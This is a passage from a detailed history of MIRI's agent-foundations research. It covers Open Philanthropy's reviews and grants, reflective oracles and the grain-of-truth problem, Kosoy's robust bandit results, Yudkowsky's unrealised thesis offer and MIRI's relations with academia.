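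Soares had a good answer to that. The paper describes an environment in which a single fair coin toss settles every result in a long batch, and the forecaster sees the results only when the batch is over. After a long batch of heads, an expert who always predicts heads has a better record than one who correctly says 50 per cent. The standard method therefore predicts heads for the next batch, and half the time it is badly wrong. Specialists could evidently misread the paper, though the first reviewer blamed its unfamiliar notation and messy presentation. Soares accepted that the notation was stranger than necessary.

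### Errors, speed and purpose

Gaps in proofs and misdescriptions of earlier work are faults in any discipline, and only the online-learning paper did badly on these. No reviewer reported a mathematical error in the other two papers in the published reviews.

Complaints about speed depend more on a field's aims. Economists valued Nash's proof that equilibria exist long before anyone knew how hard it is to find one. Economists or philosophers, whom Open Philanthropy did not ask to review the work, might likewise have thought it worthwhile to state what good reasoning about mathematics would involve and to show that it is possible, even if the method was slow.

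But slowness matters more here than it did for Nash. The first reviewer of the online-learning paper observed that the whole problem arises because computing power is limited, so solving it with a method that assumes unlimited computing power is close to "self-defeating". Soares explains in his reply why a researcher might start with an impractical method, but he does not show that a practical one will follow, and the reviewers had no evidence that it would.

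The complaints about motivation are harder to classify. Computer scientists who wanted better tools for making decisions were bound to be disappointed by papers with another aim. But referees in philosophy or economics would also want to know why these conditions mattered, and "Inductive Coherence" did not explain why. One of the advisers noted that the paper did not suggest any connection to safety.

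Soares said that neither paper on logical uncertainty was particularly compelling on its own. "Inductive Coherence" showed how a reasoner could respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The online-learning paper showed how a reasoner could pick up statistical patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. MIRI found it interesting that the simplest methods of doing these two things were incompatible. Garrabrant and colleagues then found a method that does both, and released it as "Logical Induction" in September 2016.

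No outside reviewer was assigned both papers, so none was well placed to see this. The review's design probably made the work look less interesting than it was. But authors are supposed to explain why a result matters, and readers of a published paper cannot be expected to guess what it will lead to.

Yudkowsky had made a more general objection before the reviews came in, in an email that Soares reproduces. He thought that the most useful ideas in AI safety would turn out to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, a result is no worse because a student could derive it in two days. But trivial results are also easy to derive, so an outsider needs another way to tell them from useful ones.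 The best available test is whether a result leads to further results. The two papers did better on that test than their reviewers expected, since combining them produced logical induction within months.

### What Soares predicted

Before sending out the papers, Open Philanthropy's Nick Beckstead asked Soares to predict how reviewers would respond. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviews:

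| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favourable review |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| Online learning | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two unfavourable reviews |
| Optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | "Very mixed" |

He predicted the tone of the criticism well. He expected most reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" to say that the mathematics was correct but perhaps not hard, and that they didn't quite see what problem it solved or what it was for. He also expected reviewers of the online-learning paper to complain that it ignored obvious simplifications.

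He expected most readers not to understand the theorem-prover paper, but it received the best review. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer did.

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If so, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the work. The theorem-prover paper is evidence against the warning, because its reviewer needed no such discussions. But that paper was written for an existing field, so MIRI may have been right about the others.

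Soares had also wanted the reviewers to see a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. He had room for it on his list because he counted the two papers on logical uncertainty as a single result. He gave it at least a 40 per cent chance of a good review, the highest of any on the list. Open Philanthropy did not include it among the five results it reviewed.

### The verdict and the money

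Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the theorem-prover paper. It summed up its advisers' view by comparing all the reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. This is less damning than MIRI's 2015 spending of $1.65 million makes it sound, because the sample left out most of the work of longer-serving staff, and nobody outside MIRI had yet been able to study a written version of its best result.

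The word "unsupervised" mattered to the advisers, who thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more in the same time. Many of the reviewers' complaints were about flaws a supervisor would normally catch in a draft, such as odd notation, missing references and no explanation of why a result mattered. MIRI paid its researchers to do this research full time, but they seem to have had too few colleagues who would read a paper the way a specialist would.

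Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided on $500,000 for one year. Most of its reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. It credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, hoped to increase the number and variety of people working on AI risk, and wanted to compensate MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. It also acknowledged that its assessment could be wrong.

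The foundation's reservations included MIRI's limited contact with mainstream academia. It thought MIRI often communicated in an "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way, which had made AI researchers more dismissive of the subject and reluctant to be associated with it. If so, MIRI may have put off potentially sympathetic computer scientists before they had looked at any of its theorems.

In October 2017 the foundation made its next grant, a much larger one of $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). One reason was that a machine learning researcher had written a "very positive review" of logical induction. The foundation described this person as interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field, and it had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited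 about MIRI's research. The other reason was that the foundation had by then made several more AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research changed less than the size of its grant. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had at least some chance of proving extremely valuable. It did not publish the favourable review or name the reviewer, so outsiders can examine the detailed criticism from 2016 but not the later praise. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) adds that the grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget and depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

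Open Philanthropy then made two more grants for general support. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, and in 2020 the foundation gave $7,703,750, which MIRI (2020) called its largest grant to date. A committee set both amounts by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. These grants are poor evidence about agent foundations in particular, because they supported MIRI as a whole, and MIRI was by then concentrating on its engineering-heavy research.

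### Dewey's assessment, and deep learning since

Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the case for MIRI's agenda as part of the 2016 review. In 2017, when he led the foundation's work on technical AI safety, he published his own view of it. He agreed that AIXI and CDT are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason and choose. But he gave a mature version of the research only about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. Once he allowed for other approaches, such as training systems to reason in ways that people approve of, his estimate fell to about 10 per cent. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system.

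Dewey also considered why so few AI researchers supported the work. MIRI was outside the academic system and wrote in an unfamiliar way, which might have put people off. He did not think this fully explained their lack of interest, because the reviewers had described the papers accurately and had praised one of them. That seems right, since dismissive readers would probably not have checked the lemmas.

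He reached the opposite conclusion about philosophers. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance, and blamed social dynamics and poor communication for its lack of support among professionals. He based this mainly on conversations with very few philosophers and partly on the absence of good objections. Schwarz and MacAskill had both published detailed objections by the end of 2019, so this part of his assessment now looks weaker than the part about computer science.

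In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers also agreed that this research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced "transformative" AI within 20 years. Halfway through that period, deep learning looks likely to do so. The most capable AI systems all come from deep learning, and they already do much of the work of skilled programmers and mathematicians. Their designers did not derive them from a theory of rational agency, and none of the results reviewed in 2016 is known to have helped make them safe.

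Soares had not expected advanced AI to be based on logic, but he had hoped that basic research could still change what kind was built first, so that people would understand how it reasoned. That has not happened, and MIRI has since turned from technical research to public warnings, as *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) explains. The advisers, however, were predicting how useful the work would be for safety, and a logician would find the theorems just as interesting if deep learning had never been invented.

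## How was the work on embedded agency received?

Open Philanthropy's reviewers never saw the MIRI paper that Soares had thought most likely to impress them. It offered a solution to a problem game theorists had posed in 1993, and a refereed conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), published it in 2016. Since then, computer scientists at several universities and at Google have worked on embedded agents, usually taking one difficulty at a time and stating it in terms their field already used.

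### What AIXI assumes

Most of this work begins with AIXI. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter built it by combining decision theory, which applies when an agent already has the right probabilities, with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which supplies probabilities when nobody knows them. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives one whose program is n bits long a weight of about 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards the programs that don't match its observations and plans with the rest. Hutter argued that this was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he called it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but granted that it is more a definition than an algorithm.

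The assumptions behind all this fail once the agent is part of its environment. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI has no complete model of a world that contains itself or another AIXI. It assumes that its way of choosing never changes, so it cannot foresee an event that rewrites its program. It also treats each action as an input from outside that nothing in the environment could have predicted, but an embedded agent may face others who have studied it.

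Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a much more radical model in 2012. In its most extreme form, the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the environment. Wyeth and Hutter think this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. The researchers who kept most of the AIXI model and repaired one part of it proved more.

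### The grain of truth problem

Suppose two players repeat the same game forever and neither knows the other's strategy. Each starts by assigning probabilities to a set of strategies the other might use, updates them by Bayes' theorem, and always makes the best reply to its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that their play will approach a Nash equilibrium if each initially gave positive probability to the strategy the other uses. They called this condition a "grain of truth".

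The condition is very hard to meet because the opponent's real strategy is a best reply to the opponent's own beliefs. The set of strategies that the players consider must therefore contain the best replies to beliefs about that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy in it cooperates until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects if that happens sooner, and defects from then on. After any defection, the opponent is sure to defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, a player only has to decide when to start defecting, so each best reply is already in the set.

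Once tit for tat is added, the set no longer contains every best reply. A player who has just defected may now do best to cooperate again, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat and will cooperate in return, but no strategy in the enlarged set does that. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding the missing strategy changes what the opponent should believe, and so changes the opponent's best reply, which may again lie outside the set. The set of all possible strategies contains every best reply, but it is too large for anyone to assign positive probability to each member. The set of all computable strategies is small enough, but a best reply to beliefs about all of them is generally not computable.

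Game theorists made little progress in finding a large set that works. Between 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar, and separately Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that no set can have certain combinations of desirable properties.

### An oracle that may answer at random

The solution came from MIRI's attempt to describe players as ordinary parts of the world. Game theorists list the players separately from everything else, but *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that a player is a physical object like a rock or a cloud. Fallenstein and Taylor were at MIRI, and Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley.

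They illustrate the difficulty with a game called matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. They also cannot both correctly predict a definite choice, because the one that was going to lose would choose differently. A device that could tell whether any ordinary program ever stops would not help, because it could not analyse an opponent that used the same device.

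Fallenstein and colleagues therefore imagined a different device, a reflective oracle. A user gives it a program and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Allowing the oracle to answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2 removes the paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

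An agent can use the oracle to choose between heads and tails without simulating anyone. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + (U(heads) − U(tails))/2, where U is the expected utility of each choice on a scale from 0 to 1. Then it asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes.

Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let h be the probability that the mismatcher plays heads. The matcher expects h from playing heads and 1 − h from playing tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability h. If h were above 1/2, the matcher would always play heads, the mismatcher would always play tails, and h would be 0. If h were below 1/2, the matcher would always play tails, the mismatcher would always play heads, and h would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so h must be 1/2, and a similar argument shows that the matcher also plays heads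 half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the players reach it because the oracle's answers are random.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, that agents who use one in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium corresponds to some such oracle. A five-page version appeared in 2015 at a workshop on logic, rationality and interaction. Their agents follow causal decision theory, which MIRI's decision theorists rejected, so a game theorist could accept the result without taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

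### How Leike and colleagues used it

Jan Leike was at the Australian National University when he and his MIRI co-authors applied reflective oracles to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They used the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with the help of one fixed reflective oracle. This set includes every computable strategy. It also includes the best replies to beliefs about the set, because finding one only requires comparing the values of actions, which the same oracle can do. Each player can therefore give the other's strategy a positive probability.

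No program can reproduce a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approach one. At stage k, the program has a table of approximate answers to the first k questions. It checks that the table is consistent by running the programs in those questions for k steps each. It then looks for a more precise table that also covers the next question, and goes back a stage if no consistent one exists. Each answer converges, but nobody can tell how close it is to its limit at any stage. This is also the main weakness of logical induction.

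They also found that a grain of truth is not enough when players don't know what game they are in. In one example, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three and could win every round by sticking to heads. But each player is almost certain that changing its routine would end its rewards forever, so neither experiments. Leike and colleagues solved this with Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s. The player picks a hypothesis at random, with the chance of each set by its current probability, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then picks again. The players then experiment enough that the probability of each making a nearly best reply approaches 1.

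An academic community could easily recognize the paper as work in its field. Kalai and Lehrer had published the problem in *Econometrica*, and Hutter had included it in a 2009 list of open questions about universal AI. Leike and colleagues used the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, and included a small dictionary for game theorists. They did not mention AI safety. The proofs of the results about several agents are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), so a university had examined part of this work for a degree. But the agents still have unlimited computing power, and nothing in the environment can alter them.

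### Has anyone solved it?

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They supplied the missing proof and explained why the impossibility theorems do not rule it out. Foster and Young's theorem, for instance, covers games whose payoffs have been shifted by small random amounts. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players do not randomise, and in matching pennies they cannot learn to predict each other. The new result does not cover arbitrary shifts of this kind, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

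The solution also requires every player to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption "critical" and find it hard to justify, though they suggest that members of a common culture might share something similar. Meulemans and colleagues describe the effect as "precomputed consistency", since the oracle makes the players' beliefs consistent before they meet. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak wrote in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that finding a "general and natural" class of strategies "remains open" despite the progress with reflective oracles.

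Both views are reasonable. Kalai and Lehrer asked for a large set of strategies that contains its own best replies, and Wyeth and colleagues have proved that one exists. But Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem was appealing partly because players could reach equilibrium by learning about each other, without prior coordination. Wyeth and colleagues' result relies on a shared oracle, which requires a great deal of it.

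### Learning from partial descriptions

Vanessa Kosoy has taken a different approach, dropping the requirement that one of the agent's hypotheses describe the world completely. A hypothesis can state some regularities and leave the rest open, so an agent can use it in a world too complicated for the agent to model. Learning theorists already had a name for this difficulty, calling a problem "unrealizable" when the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses.

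Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies this idea to one of the simplest problems in learning theory. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, without knowing what they pay on average. In Kosoy's version, a hypothesis gives only a range of possibilities for each arm, and an adversary may choose anything within the range in every round. A hypothesis might say, for example, that arm A pays between 40 and 70 cents on average and arm B between 30 and 90. If it is true, the most that anyone can guarantee is 40 cents a round, by choosing A. The learner does not know which hypothesis is true, and its regret after T rounds is:

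regret = T × (best guaranteed average payoff) − (expected total payoff)

A learner that averages 38 cents over 1,000 rounds in this example has a regret of $20. Kosoy proved that for a large class of such problems, a learner can keep its regret roughly proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. Playing four times as many rounds then doubles the total regret, so the average regret per round halves. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy extended the approach to more general decisions, including some in which actions change the learner's situation. The paper appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory, one of the field's main venues.

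These results avoid one of the reviewers' main complaints from 2016 because they bound the learner's losses after any given number of rounds, not just in the limit. They did not show that a computer could run the learner in a reasonable time, a question Kosoy and Pathak took up in 2026. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast learner for problems in which the arms and outcomes are points in a ball and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. They also proved that small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a higher-dimensional version of a triangle, make the problem NP-hard, so a fast general method almost certainly does not exist. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, their learner had a regret of about T^(2/3) after T rounds, or 10,000 after a million rounds. Working from their notes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to about √T, or 1,000.

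Kosoy was able to publish this work without hiding her motives. Her paper with Pathak opens with the danger of a superintelligence whose goals differ from people's, but the mathematics connects with established research throughout. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule of maximising the worst-case expected payoff from axioms in 1989, and there is a large literature on bandit problems. Kosoy wrote the 2024 paper with a scholarship from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and advice from the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz, and by 2026 she was in the Technion's mathematics faculty. MIRI helped to fund the 2024 paper. MIRI and a British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, both supported *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025).

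Kosoy and her co-authors got these theorems by leaving out much of what makes embedded agency strange. In a bandit problem, the environment cannot read or rewrite the learner's code. The standard of success can also be low. If a hypothesis does not constrain how the other player in a prisoner's dilemma will behave, the best guaranteed payoff is the one for mutual defection, so a learner that always defects has no regret.

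### Agents that predict themselves

Other researchers have tried to put the agent into its own model. The simplest way is to have AIXI treat its actions like its observations, as further output from the same unknown program. People had usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter considered an environment that gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. They showed that for some sequences of actions, the modified agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule, although the original AIXI would learn it and a person would see it almost at once.

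The proof shows a weaker failure than people had assumed, because an adversary picks the actions in it and the agent might never choose them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also found that a standard correction to the agent's probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment that a program could run. They called MIRI's version of AIXI with a reflective oracle "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)", but noted that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

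MIRI's oracle has also helped to complete a theory developed outside MIRI. In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues published a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own future choices. Their results assumed that the agent's actual policy was among those it considered possible, but they did not construct a set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using a reflective oracle.

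Meulemans and colleagues went further in November 2025, in a paper of about 200 pages. Most of them worked on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, and Hutter was a co-author. In their theory, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. Learning about itself can therefore change how it expects others to act.

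The effect is largest when agents resemble each other. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. A universe with two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits, but one with two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. An agent that favours short descriptions will give the universe with copies far more weight than any particular universe with unrelated agents. When such an agent considers cooperating with its copy in a prisoner's dilemma, it gives more weight to universes in which the copy cooperates too, and so it cooperates.

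This is evidential decision theory (EDT), and Meulemans and colleagues defend it as the right theory for an agent inside its world. They grant that causal decision theory is correct for an agent separate from its world. They also propose their approach as a replacement for FDT's counterpossibles. Their agent is unsure which program it is running, so several actions are possible as far as it knows. This is an advantage, but the agent loses it once it is certain what it will do, as in the choice between the five- and ten-dollar bills. Their agent would presumably also pay the researcher in the scandal case, as other EDT agents do.

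Self-prediction can also make bad beliefs harder to correct. The agent may take any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards, and so never depart from those habits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic way of behaving looks best under some set of beliefs.

They present all this as a theory of learning among many agents, which would interest a company whose AI systems will increasingly deal with copies of one another. They also define a new kind of equilibrium for players whose choices are evidence about each other, and credit a closely related idea to Spohn, the philosopher who defended one-boxing within CDT. But no computer can run their ideal agents, which again have to share an oracle.

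### "Embedded Agency" as a list of problems

Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency" explains through examples why the problems are hard. It proves little, so a referee would have had few theorems to check. It cites the workshop paper on reflective oracles, but also many blog posts, such as "Counterfactual Mugging Poker Game".

Academic and industrial researchers have nevertheless used it as a source of problems. Kosoy and Pathak cite it to support the view that agents need better ways to learn when none of their hypotheses is true. Meulemans and colleagues, who call it "an informal survey", go through the problems it describes and say which ones their theory addresses. Among those that remain, they list self-modification, the problem of how an agent can safely change its own program or goals while keeping the new version aligned with the old one's goals. Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem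 prover handled a narrow form of this problem for formal proofs, but none of the newer theories of learning agents solves it.

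## Did the researchers seek university places, and what did they build instead?

Yudkowsky once tried to take his decision theory to a university. By 2008 he had worked out a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but the write-up was growing into a small book. He shelved it because he wrote slowly and had a more important book to write. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, wrote that it would "make a nice PhD thesis", and that he would resume only if he could get someone to accept it as one. He repeated the offer later that year and again in 2009, but nothing came of it. He and his colleagues went on to build substitutes for much of what a university provides.

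### The thesis offer

In December 2008, in a discussion of his essay *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky asked for a professor of analytic philosophy who would let him "just write the thesis and defend it". He later complained that universities wanted eight years of class attendance first. He had no bachelor's degree, and thought he could get one quickly from a university that let him test out of its courses. But he was unwilling to attend classes for two years for a degree that he thought mainly proved attendance.

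Readers pointed out that Yudkowsky could avoid coursework by applying to British or Australasian universities, which required only a thesis. One reader suggested writing to Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University. His lack of a first degree was a bigger obstacle, because even these universities were unlikely to admit someone without one unless they had very impressive alternative credentials. Yudkowsky also asked about doctorates for work already completed, but the universities he knew of gave them only to their own former students. One person recalled a Carnegie Mellon professor saying that solving one of mathematics' most famous open problems would earn an instant doctorate.

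Nobody in these discussions reported an offer from a professor. In December 2012, when MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Is That Your True Rejection?* invited readers to discuss the essay again, one asked whether anyone had made an offer. Another answered that someone had, in the original comments, but that it "didn't go through". The original comments contain only suggestions like the one about Hájek. The episode is poor evidence about philosophy departments, because Yudkowsky advertised to blog readers and there is no sign that he applied anywhere.

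Yudkowsky also doubted that a doctorate would help. He argued that when people dismiss a strange idea because its author has no PhD, they have usually already rejected it for other reasons, and would find another objection if the author got the degree. His example was Eric Drexler, who spent six years working out the technical details of his ideas about nanotechnology and earned a doctorate for this work under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, this changed none of the critics' minds.

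The economist Robin Hanson replied that Yudkowsky should care much more about experts who could build on the work than about the average person. This is a good reply, especially for decision theory, which has few specialists. Another reader argued that a doctorate improves a person's ideas as well as their reputation, because students have to test their models and see them fail "nine times out of ten". A doctoral student in computer vision thought this description of doctoral work was far too flattering. The student spent most days writing software for a group of sociologists, and said that Yudkowsky had done more honest academic work than almost anyone the student knew in academia.

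A good supervisor would probably still have helped. When Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory nearly ten years later, many of his complaints were about unclear claims and missing literature, problems that supervisors routinely correct. Others, such as Barnett at Oxford, did write theses on similar theories. Greene, who later reviewed theories of this kind, argued in a doctoral dissertation that agents should make decisions from the standpoint of their beginning rather than their present, which is close to the idea behind UDT. Yudkowsky published his theory in 2010 through the institute he had co-founded, so no outside examiner or referee had to approve it.

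### The case for working outside universities

Soares has described problems like MIRI's as often "an awkward fit for academia". MIRI's staff said their work seldom suited journals, partly because they chose neglected problems and partly because they approached them from an unusual angle. Philosophers usually ask which choice seems reasonable to the person making it, whereas MIRI asked how to program a deterministic robot to choose well reliably. The answer may not fit the debate between causal and evidential decision theory.

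Working outside a university also saved time. Professors teach, supervise students, apply for grants and sit on committees. At MIRI, other staff formatted and submitted papers, booked conference travel and did as much of the grant work as they could. Researchers did not have to publish steadily to keep their jobs. MIRI saw no point in recreating that pressure, since it could then just as well have been part of a university. This freedom mattered to Yudkowsky, who distrusted proofs written to impress. An academic with a simple but useful idea is under pressure to surround it with harder mathematics.

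Soares (2018) gave the fullest defence of this way of working in a strategy update, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He called MIRI's aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave infinity as an example. If eight plus infinity is still infinity, what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides? Even the best mathematicians were confused about such questions in 1700, but students today can avoid that confusion by learning the better concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out. Soares thought logical induction had achieved a little deconfusion by giving a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics.

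Deconfusion may produce a useful definition or distinction without a theorem that a journal would publish. It is also hard for anyone else to tell whether it has happened. Soares conceded that people had to judge MIRI's newer research mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. In 2016, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had complained that MIRI sounded more like a mystical tradition than a research group when it blamed poor reviews on a lack of understanding. The critic bet Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable, and lost. Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

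MIRI's undiplomatic manner, which Open Philanthropy had criticised, was another disadvantage. Philosophers also had reason to be irritated. In 2009 Yudkowsky was calling Newcomb's problem solved, apart from some leftover details. He had not yet published the solution, and one reader called the theory vaporware.

The history in Soares's update partly supports the critics. Michael Faraday discovered much about electromagnetism through intuitions that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of notes. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations, and Soares observed that fields like this grew quickly once researchers could share ideas accurately. He also wrote that scientists can often correctly tell when someone's concepts are still incoherent. If so, trying to explain an idea to sceptical specialists is a good test of whether it is coherent.

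### Research that was private by default

In the same update, MIRI said its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", so results would stay inside MIRI unless someone made a case for releasing them. One worry was that a better theory of intelligence might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

Soares had accepted that risk three years earlier. Wei Dai asked him about it in June 2015, when Soares took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Soares answered that a good theory of logical uncertainty would quite likely bring advanced AI sooner, but that he would rather have ten years and end up with systems built on solid foundations than have twenty, spend nineteen on hacks and use the last for patches. He called the possibility of improving AI's capabilities "the price you have to pay".

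The new policy did not end public work on agent foundations. Demski and Garrabrant finished posting "Embedded Agency" the same month, and the policy most clearly served to protect the newer, engineering-heavy research. But it discouraged writing even about older problems. Soares wrote in a footnote that he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does. He was not putting much time into papers, so he said one on this result would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually".

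The policy also made MIRI harder to question and to join. A year later, Shlegeris invited questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, but he could not answer some of them because the work was private. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* supports the policy on the grounds that some ideas are dangerous to publish, but lists it among the reasons newcomers struggle to contribute. When the engineering-heavy research largely failed, other researchers could learn little from it because MIRI had not shared the details.

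### Attempts to reach academics

MIRI had earlier been less withdrawn. Soares became its executive director in June 2015 and said the biggest change under his leadership would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". MIRI then had three researchers, with a fourth due in August. It planned four or five more workshops that summer, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, was running a fellowship in July.

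Many of the measures Soares used to judge MIRI's success would have suited a university department. He counted papers in journals and conferences, with a separate count for prestigious ones, and papers written with outsiders. He also counted conferences attended, people who had attended a workshop, and non-employees who had proved a technical result. Between January 2015 and March 2016, MIRI produced ten papers directly related to its technical agendas.

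In 2015 MIRI researchers also took part in a Cambridge conference on self-prediction in decision theory and AI. MIRI later reported that its approach had attracted a lot of interest from professional decision theorists there, and an academic from another field had heard the same. Those reports came from people who wished MIRI well, so the papers that MIRI staff wrote with Levinstein, Kumar and Leike are better evidence, because all three academics put their names to the results.

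Some attempts failed for reasons that had little to do with MIRI's manner. One researcher described on LessWrong how journals had repeatedly rejected a paper on anthropics, the study of what people should conclude from the fact that they exist. The paper treated anthropic puzzles as questions about decisions, but some reviewers were committed to treating them as questions about probability, and others found the paper unimportant. Reviewers also complained that it was badly explained but disagreed about which parts were bad.

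Other people worked on closely related questions from inside universities. Vincent Conitzer, Oesterheld's co-author, directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon. Levinstein and Greene worked on decision theory as philosophers. None of them had to persuade a university to recognise a new subject, because game theory and decision theory were already established in their departments.

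In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, three researchers discussed how to involve more such people, which was still an open question. One asked whether the field should keep its "idiosyncratic current form" or become more like an ordinary academic subject. They also asked what they would do with two capable full-time staff and $500,000. One answer was to reverse the usual mentoring arrangement. A junior person who had read widely about AI alignment would become research assistant to an experienced academic in, say, information theory, and together they would look for a connection between the two subjects.

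The junior partner could warn the academic about mistakes the alignment community already recognized. For example, someone new to the subject might assume that a trained AI system will pursue whatever goal its training rewarded. But the three also worried that an academic might enjoy the puzzles and lose interest in safety. They knew of no introduction respectable enough for an academic to cite when justifying such a project. One of them said, "You don't convince academics with money. You convince them with ideas." On this view, an academic has to see that a problem is interesting and solvable, and that their own methods might solve it. Kosoy's work on bandit problems and the paper on the grain of truth problem both met these conditions.

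Paying a university to adopt the subject might not have worked either. A contributor to *The role of academia in AI safety* distinguished between funding a particular professor's project, which a donor can judge on its merits, and endowing a professorship in AI safety. The contributor suspected that a university would spend the endowment on whatever its professors were already doing and add the words "AGI safety" to its press releases.

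### Substitutes for a department

By 2026 researchers had found replacements for several of a department's services:

| Service | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Salaries | Nonprofits, private donors and research grants |
| Training | Workshops, fellowships and informal mentoring |
| Review | Comments on LessWrong and similar forums |
| Meetings | ILIAD and the conferences at Carnegie Mellon |
| Degrees | None |
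| Replacing people who leave | None that lasts beyond a grant or an employer's support |

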